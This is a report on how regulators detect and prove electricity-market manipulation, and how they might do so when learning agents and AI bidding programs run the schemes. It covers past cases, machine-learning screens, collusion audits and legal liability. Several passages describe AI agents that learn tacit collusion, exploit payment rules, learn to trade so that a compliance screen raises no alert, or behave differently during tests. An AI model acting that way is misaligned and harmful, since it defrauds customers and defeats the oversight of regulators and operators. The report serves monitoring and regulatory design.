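Two recent penalties concerned gas. Spain fined Enet Energy €1 million for eight attempts at manipulation in 2023, and ACER reports that Hungary's regulator fined Hungaro Energy for manipulating the gas market.

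### How the best-known schemes came to light

Investigators learned about most of Enron's strategies from Enron's own documents. Its lawyers described the strategies in memos in December 2000, but FERC didn't publish the memos until May 2002, after the company had gone bankrupt. CAISO then searched its records for trades that matched the strategies.

The market's own staff had noticed some of Enron's conduct earlier. In May 1999, Enron scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a line that could carry only 15. The California Power Exchange investigated, and Enron eventually paid $25,000. The incident revealed a weakness in the rules but did not lead anyone to discover the other strategies. Electronic tags should now make a loop like Death Star easier to find, although an analyst may still have to connect several schedules.

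JP Morgan's scheme came to light much faster, because the operators were paying for it. The bank was using its first strategy by September 2010. By March 2011 CAISO had asked FERC for an emergency change to the payment rules, and it needed another in June. Fixing one rule at a time was inadequate because the bank could move on to new strategies. The market monitors in California and the Midwest referred the bank to FERC. FERC also barred the bank's trading company from selling at market prices for six months because the company had given misleading information.

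In Barclays' case, FERC began investigating in 2007, while the trading was still going on. It had the traders' messages as evidence of their purpose, but still took until 2013 to order a penalty. The trades took place outside the auctions, and the swaps that gained value from them were in a market that FERC didn't regulate. FERC got regular access to data on such positions only after an agreement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 2014.

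A current screen might well flag all three companies' trades. But FERC designed many of its screens after learning how such schemes worked, so their success against the old schemes would be weak evidence of how well they detect new ones.

### Machine learning in surveillance

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that financial regulators have begun to use artificial intelligence to monitor companies' exposures and communications. Software that reads messages could have quickly found the ones in which Barclays' traders discussed their aims, but energy regulators usually obtain a company's messages only after opening an investigation.

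FERC employs data scientists and has moved its gas surveillance to the cloud. It describes its new electricity tools mainly as dashboards with adjustable settings rather than models that learn to recognize manipulation. No energy regulator appears to have published how often a machine-learning tool flags honest trades or misses manipulative ones.

Those rates would matter a great deal because manipulation is presumably rare. Suppose a model examines 100,000 days of companies' trading, of which 100 involve manipulation. If it correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest days, it produces 999 false alerts, and only about 8 percent of its alerts are right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest days instead, about 47 percent of its alerts would be right.

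Training such a model is also difficult because regulators confirm only a few cases a year, and those are the schemes that existing methods found. A model could instead learn what ordinary trading looks like, without any confirmed cases, and flag anything unusual. But it would also flag honest traders who had found a new way to make money.

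## Whether monitors would catch and prove a scheme run by AI

Auction software treats a bid the same way whether a person or a program wrote it, and so do most of the screens that search completed trades. If an agent repeated a known scheme, monitors would have roughly the same chance of noticing it as when people ran it. Proving a violation would be harder, because investigators in many of the big cases relied on messages, recorded calls and written plans, which a program might never produce.

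### Which schemes the current tools would notice

No monitor appears to have published a test of its tools against learning agents. The assessments in this table are inferences from the tools' design and from past cases.

| Scheme | What responds to the conduct, whoever causes it | What detection depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic withholding | Automatic replacement of high offers in US auctions | Thresholds and a good estimate of the plant's costs |
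| Physical withholding | Comparison of required and offered capacity | Repair records that the owner holds |
| Increase-decrease gaming | The operator's rising redispatch bill | Knowing what each plant would have offered honestly |
| Virtual bids with a transmission right | PJM's forfeiture rule and searches for losing trades | Data on positions, some of which other regulators hold |
| Make-whole schemes | Comparison of payments to similar plants | Similar plants that aren't using the scheme |
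| Baseline inflation | Comparison with customers outside the programme | Meter data that suppliers or aggregators may hold |
| Tacit collusion | Limits on any high offer in a congested area | Statistical tests that are still experimental |

In the United States, the operator's software automatically replaces offers above a certain limit, so for economic withholding it hardly matters whether a person or an AI chose the offer. Because higher offers would earn it less, a profit-seeking agent would probably learn to offer just below the limit, which would still do some damage, though less than if there were no limit.

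Those automatic tests look for offers that are too high, so they can miss schemes such as increase-decrease gaming, which starts with a northern plant offering power for less than it costs to produce. The operator would probably notice the growing redispatch bill first, and then struggle to work out which plants were responsible. A plant with costs of $55 that offers at $20 is suspicious only if the monitor knows its costs and can rule out an innocent reason, such as avoiding an expensive shutdown.

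FERC's searches for losing trades should work about as well on an agent as on Constellation's traders, because the searches compare losses with positions and don't depend on motive. An agent might even be easier to catch, because it has no reason to disguise its trades unless doing so increases its reward. A company could accidentally reward disguise by running its own compliance screen and reducing the agent's reward whenever the screen raises an alert. The agent could then avoid the deduction either by giving up the scheme or by trading in a way that the screen doesn't flag.

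Comparing make-whole payments could be less useful if most batteries in an area use the same bidding program, because they may all collect the same inflated payments and none of them will look unusual. Baseline inflation is hard to see when it is spread across many homes. A paper mill that stops its generators is conspicuous, but if 100,000 homes each use slightly more power at 7 p.m., monitors could mistake the increase for the effect of a cold evening.

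The most likely sign of a scheme that nobody has described would be its cost, because a payment far above the market price looks odd even to someone who doesn't understand how the recipient earned it. The monitor would also have to act quickly. JP Morgan tried 12 strategies, and CAISO needed two emergency rule changes within a few months. An agent that retrained every night could switch strategies before a monthly screen had run twice.

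### Searching offers for signs of a cartel

Tacit collusion leaves no unusual payment to trace, so researchers have tried to detect it from the offers. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) tested this approach on two Italian cases.

In 2010, three companies with four plants in Italy's Campania region discovered that the grid operator needed their plants on Sundays and holidays. They priced their power too high to sell in the day-ahead auction, then took turns selling it in the balancing market at about two and a half times the day-ahead price. In 2016, two companies near Brindisi did something similar. The larger one began withholding alone, and the other joined in without any known communication. Balancing costs rose by €320 million from the year before.

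Proz and Huber described each hour's balancing offers with statistics such as their variance and the gap between the two lowest. Cartels often leave traces in these statistics, for example when the companies meant to lose all bid well above the winner. Proz and Huber also added four measures of day-ahead withholding: the number of offers, the quantity offered, the number accepted and the quantity accepted. They trained a combination of five machine-learning methods on three-quarters of the hours and used it to classify the rest.

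| Data | Balancing offers only | With the withholding measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campania, only the suspected plants | 61 percent correct | 79 percent correct |
| Brindisi, only the suspected plants | 90 percent correct | 96 percent correct |
| Both regions, all companies | 99 percent correct | 98 percent correct |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because half the hours in each sample were collusive and guessing would have been right half the time. Collusion is presumably much rarer in real markets. If one hour in 100 were collusive and the method correctly classified 98 percent of both collusive and non-collusive hours, about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

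The test was also fairly easy. All the competitive hours came after the collusion ended, so the program may partly have learned to tell one season from another. It had also trained on other hours from the same case. A monitor would need a program that could learn from the Campania case and then recognize collusion in Brindisi, and Proz and Huber don't report testing this. Because they had only two cases, they warn of overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its examples.

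The Brindisi result is still encouraging for detecting schemes run by algorithms, because the two companies' offers were recognizable even though the companies apparently never communicated. In their review of screening methods, *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2023) also see considerable potential for machine learning.

### What Alberta's anonymous offers revealed

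Researchers can also use machine learning to check whether a market's published data would help companies collude. In *Information and Transparency*, Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the sellers in Alberta's old trading report, as a rival company might. The grid operator released the sellers' names 60 days later, so a company could train a program on the older, named offers and use it to identify who made new ones.

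Before August 2013, the program attributed offers to the right company 86 percent of the time. It relied on the size of each offer and the digits after the decimal point in its price. On the first day of a month, for example, TransCanada's prices ended in 6 cents, or in 6 cents plus a multiple of 9.

That August, Alberta's market monitor published its allegation that companies were tagging their offers. TransCanada's price endings became much more random, and the program's accuracy dropped below 50 percent in some cases. Its accuracy later recovered as the program learned the new patterns.

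This shows that ordinary methods were enough to identify who made the anonymous offers, and a bidding agent could use the same methods. It doesn't prove collusion, because a trader might mark its offers just to find them in the report. A screen can also go out of date quickly. One that searched for TransCanada's price endings would have worked well until the monitor described its suspicions in public.

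### Auditing a program's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that doesn't depend on a known pattern. It asks whether a seller could have earned more by reacting better to the market it faced. A competing seller takes any profit it can find by undercutting, while a colluding one leaves that profit untouched. They measure the missed profit as calibrated regret:

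R = (1/T) · max over σ of Σₜ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is what it would have earned in that round at price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price the seller charged, such as $149 whenever it charged $150. T is the number of rounds.

In the invented grid, C and D can collude by both asking for $150. C then earns $7,500 an hour, but would have earned $14,850 by asking for $149. The difference of $7,350 an hour is its regret, so it fails the audit. If C asks for $79 while D offers at its cost of $80, C could not have done better. Its regret is zero and it passes, even though customers pay $29 more than C's costs. The audit can therefore distinguish collusion from market power, which is impossible from high prices alone, but it does not restrain market power.

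The main difficulty is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. Given C's share of sales, undercutting by a dollar raises its profit only if its costs are below $148. If the auditor accepts that C's costs might be $148, the collusive price looks competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found the same problem in simulations. Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor allowed only a narrow range of possible costs, but passed when the range extended far above their true costs.

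Honest sellers can also fail the audit. The original version required a program to try every possible price now and then, so that the auditor could estimate what each price would have earned. The refined version drops that requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the audit also catches programs that have only made statistical mistakes. The Swiss battery agents that missed a far more profitable price would probably have failed because they charged too little.

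A power market monitor should be able to run this audit better than most competition authorities. It has every company's offers, so it can rerun the auction with a different price instead of estimating the result, and it already estimates many plants' costs. Batteries would still be a problem because their costs are hard to estimate. Nobody appears to have tried the audit on real electricity offers.

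### Inspecting, questioning and retraining the program

A regulator with access to the program could look for collusion there, but it would need to do more than check whether the program uses rivals' past prices. That check has been suggested because a program would seem to need those prices to punish a rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) repeated Calvano and colleagues' experiment with programs that could see only their own past prices, and they still kept prices high. Each program had learned to punish its own price cuts with a period of low prices that made the cuts unprofitable.

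To test for collusion, Courthoud proposes retraining one program while its rivals' programs stay fixed. If the programs were colluding, the retrained one learns to exploit the others and earns more, but if they were competing, it finds no better strategy. He concedes that companies could not afford to retrain their programs for a regulator and that rivals would not keep theirs fixed in a real market. He therefore proposes, as a practical version, retraining a copy on one company's recent data.

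The test would probably also flag programs that keep prices high by mistake, because a retrained copy could profitably undercut them too. Customers would still be paying the high prices, but a court could consider the flag a false alarm because those programs cannot punish anyone.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) instead examines the programs themselves. The auditor freezes both companies' programs, records what each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices, and draws an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow it. With three possible prices, there are nine pairs. In a competitive case, all nine may lead straight to the pair of low prices. In a typical collusive case, most pairs lead first to a punishment, and only from there back to the high price. The auditor looks for that bottleneck and doesn't need to know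 costs or demand.

In a test of this method on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, three measures of the arrows' layout had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with how collusive the profits were, so each accounted for a third to nearly half of the variation. These correlations are strong enough to help decide whom to investigate but too weak to convict anyone. The measures also miss collusion that relies on a threat of permanent low prices. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method would treat as competitive contained such a threat.

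Testing an agent's responses would be much harder in a power auction. The agent may react to wind, demand and line limits as well as to prices, so the auditor could never test every situation.

### Proof when nobody planned the scheme

Investigators have usually learned the purpose of a scheme from people's own words, as they did with Barclays, Reliant and TransAlta. The market operator did not notice the Campania cartel until an anonymous tip led investigators to its secret communications.

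The program itself could replace some of this evidence. An investigator can rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed, which isn't possible with a human trader. For example, the investigator could take the agent that holds a 500-megawatt transmission right and loses money on 50 virtual megawatts every hour, and set the right to zero. If the agent stops buying, the right was the reason for the purchases. This works only if the company has kept the version it was using, and a program that keeps learning overwrites itself.

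Such a replay shows why the program traded, but FERC also has to prove that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. No court appears to have decided how that requirement applies to a scheme that a program devised. A court would presumably consider what the people in charge knew at the time.

Suppose the agent trades for 30 days. Its virtual purchases lose $108,000, and the right pays $1.08 million more than it would have without them. Perhaps nobody at the company knows about the scheme on the first day, but by the end of the month the accounts show the losses. If a manager works out where the profit comes from and leaves the agent running, the case looks much like Constellation's. If the manager sees large, steady losses and chooses not to ask about them, FERC could argue recklessness. But if the company tested the agent carefully and the losses were hard to spot among thousands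 of other trades, FERC might be able to show only negligence, which isn't enough.

Under REMIT, a European regulator has to prove less about the manager, because it can start from the artificial price or the misleading signal. That approach suits withholding and the virtual-bid scheme, which both move a price. It may suit make-whole schemes and rebates less well, because a company can sometimes collect those payments without moving the price. The regulator would then have to argue that the bids themselves were misleading.

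### The case for and against the existing law

Those who think existing law suffices can point out that FERC's rule and REMIT already hold companies responsible. The company chose the reward, gave the program access to the market and kept the profit. FERC has inferred fraud from trades that made no sense on their own, so it doesn't always need a confession. The strict liability standard that Alberta applied to TransAlta would work for software almost unchanged.

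Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) states that Britain's current framework is appropriate and that a breach caused by AI is neither excused nor mitigated on that ground.

An AI-run scheme might be hard to prove because the law distinguishes recklessness from negligence. A company that never examines its agent's trades learns less about them, so it may be harder to prosecute than one that keeps careful records. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but ordinary inattention may only be negligence.

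Responsibility may also be divided. A software vendor knows how the program works, a battery's owner knows which contracts would gain from a price change, and a trading company submits the bids. Each may know too little to recognize the scheme.

For schemes that last, the first argument seems stronger, because a monitor can alert the company by asking about the trades. A company that leaves its agent running after that can hardly claim it didn't know. The law is weaker against profits made before anyone asks, and against an agent that changes schemes every few weeks. Regulators can partly make up for this with rules for recovering money without alleging fraud, as PJM does with profits on transmission rights.

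### Competition law and the missing agreement

Tacit collusion is a harder case because competition law generally requires an agreement or something close to one. The US Supreme Court has described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". One practical reason, which Hartline and colleagues trace to a 1988 decision by Judge Breyer, is that a court can't sensibly order a company to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

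That reason is weaker for programs, because a court could order a company to remove rivals' prices from its program's inputs but can't make a manager forget them. However, Courthoud's programs colluded without seeing rivals' prices, so the order might not lower prices.

The Brindisi case suggests what would happen if two agents learned to withhold together. Without evidence of communication, the Italian authority didn't charge the two companies with collusion and examined each one's conduct separately. One accepted preventive measures and close supervision. The authority concluded that the other, though it too had contributed to the high prices, did not have a strong enough market position to be liable.

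Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, can open a market investigation and impose remedies without establishing that companies had reached an understanding. By contrast, its March 2026 statement accepts that the ban on anticompetitive agreements covers predictable pricing programs only if there is an agreement or a concerted practice, a looser form of coordination. The CMA says it is screening for algorithmic collusion. It also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, although the reward will achieve little if no employee knows what the program has learned.

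Ofgem's guidance says that using AI may break the same ban if the "effect of the AI programme" is to fix bids, prices or margins. An agreement is probably still needed, even though this wording suggests that the effect alone could be enough, because the guidance also says that the law prevails wherever the two conflict. Ofgem could also treat the conduct as abuse of a dominant position, but a small company that colludes with others may not be dominant.

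Australian law is at least as uncertain. The AEMC staff paper cites the legal scholar Chan, who argues that the country's competition act doesn't prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. Chan would require generators to notify the competition authority when they change their AI. He would also let the authority use economic analysis to prove coordination if the company knew about the conduct and took no reasonable steps to prevent it.

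An agreement may be easier to find if competitors buy the same bidding software. Harrington (2024) derives a test for whether companies coordinated their decision to adopt a pricing program. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if they coordinated, but not if they decided independently. The test could be useful for batteries that share a software provider, but a regulator would need to know which software each battery uses.

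### Duties for companies that automate their bids

The European Union has required some of that information since 2024, when it introduced notification and control duties for algorithmic trading. The national regulator can also ask these companies to describe their strategies, trading limits and tests. These records would make it hard for a company that ignored its own controls to argue that it had been careful. But the rules don't require a company to show that its agent hasn't learned a profitable form of manipulation, and it is unclear how a company could show this.

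Australia regulates the bids more directly. Companies may not submit false or misleading bids, and they may change a bid only when material conditions change. They must also record the information behind the decision, the basis of the strategy and who authorized its use.

These records could be very useful against a program. However, the AEMC staff understand that the files from one leading program technically comply but contain little information. The rule also judges a changed bid by what the company actually believed, even if the belief was unreasonable. That standard makes sense for a trader with a hunch, but it is unclear what a learning agent believes when it moves 50 megawatts to a higher price. The staff suggest marking bids from automated software so analysts can compare them with other bids.

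In Britain, Ofgem expects companies to keep an audit trail showing that they have tested their AI for possible breaches of competition law. IT directors and managers can be personally responsible for a breach, and companies can be fined up to 10 percent of turnover. But Ofgem's guidance also says that AI systems can't be fully tested or explained, so it leaves open how much testing is enough. Ofgem has since consulted on good practice for AI assurance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*.

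The CMA advises companies that use language models to stress-test their prompts and consider adding explicit instructions not to collude. Such instructions may help, but the metal-trading experiment suggests that aggressive profit targets can cancel them out.

### Limiting offers and publishing less

Bid mitigation has the advantage of not requiring proof of manipulation. It limits the price whether one agent has market power or several have learned to collude. European markets could adopt it where a few plants control a congested area, but they would need cost estimates that many of them lack. Limits set too low would also deprive plants of income they need to stay open.

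Publishing less about rivals' offers is aimed specifically at collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this approach. It finds that when companies change prices at different times, the outcome depends strongly on what information their programs use. For Australia, the AEMC staff mention the options of delaying the release of past bids or publishing only the grid limits that currently matter.

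Secrecy has drawbacks, though. Proz and Huber could study the Italian cases only because the market operator there publishes every offer. Small companies may also rely on public data that large ones can gather for themselves. Publishing the data after several months looks like a better compromise than withholding it permanently, because researchers could still use it but it would arrive too late to help a program punish a price cut. In Alberta, however, the program learned from old offers with names attached to recognize who made new, anonymous ones. A delay therefore helps only if the market also stops publishing recent offers individually.

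### Records and tests before use

Better records would make a scheme easier to prove. A company should be able to reproduce any bid, which means keeping the version of the program, the data it received and the exact formula for its reward. The formula matters most because it would show whether a battery's program counted make-whole payments, which outsiders still don't know about the Californian case. For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the formula is the full set of instructions. Regulators would have to make such records compulsory, or companies that didn't keep them would be better protected than those that did.

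Testing an agent in a simulated market works better for some schemes than for others. A company can check for the virtual-bid scheme by running the investigator's comparison in advance, with and without the transmission right. The simulator must connect the right to the day-ahead price, but it doesn't need to include a rival.

Collusion is much harder to test for. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that programs that had colluded in training consistently stopped when they entered a new environment. A program might therefore look competitive in a regulator's test and collude again once it had adapted to its usual rivals. The economists also found that collusion survived the move better when the programs could choose only from a restricted set of strategies, and they conclude that regulators should watch for companies that coordinate the design of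 their programs.

Hartline and colleagues point out that a regulator can test a pricing program on only a tiny share of the inputs it might receive. They also mention Volkswagen, whose cars had software that behaved differently during emissions tests. A trading agent could also behave differently during tests, without anyone intending it, if it had learned that certain conditions never occur in the real market.

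Ofgem has proposed a 12-month pilot of a sandbox in which energy companies could test AI before using it. The pilot would be most valuable if companies had to bring the reward formula they intend to use and the contracts it counts.

### Repairing the rule that makes a scheme pay

Changing the payment is the most reliable remedy for increase-decrease gaming, make-whole schemes and baseline inflation. An agent that seeks only profit will eventually abandon a scheme that loses money, so the operator doesn't have to find out who was using it. In the Swiss battery simulation, removing the agents' planned charging from the calculation eliminated almost all of their profit.

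Operators usually repair a rule only after somebody has exploited it, as happened with CAISO's make-whole payments to JP Morgan and later to batteries. A repair can also create a new loophole or hurt honest companies that relied on the old payment.

Operators could find some of these loopholes first by training their own agents to exploit a proposed rule. An agent's failure to find a scheme would prove little, but finding one would be useful to the operator even if the agent needed staged training or other help. The operator would also run the actual auction software, so its agents could discover loopholes that a simplified model leaves out.

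Changing a payment formula is less promising against collusion, because it doesn't remove the reason to keep prices high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results "an alarm bell" and leave market designs that prevent collusion to future research. Until then, limits on offers in congested areas are probably the best protection, because they work without anyone having to decide whether the agents colluded.
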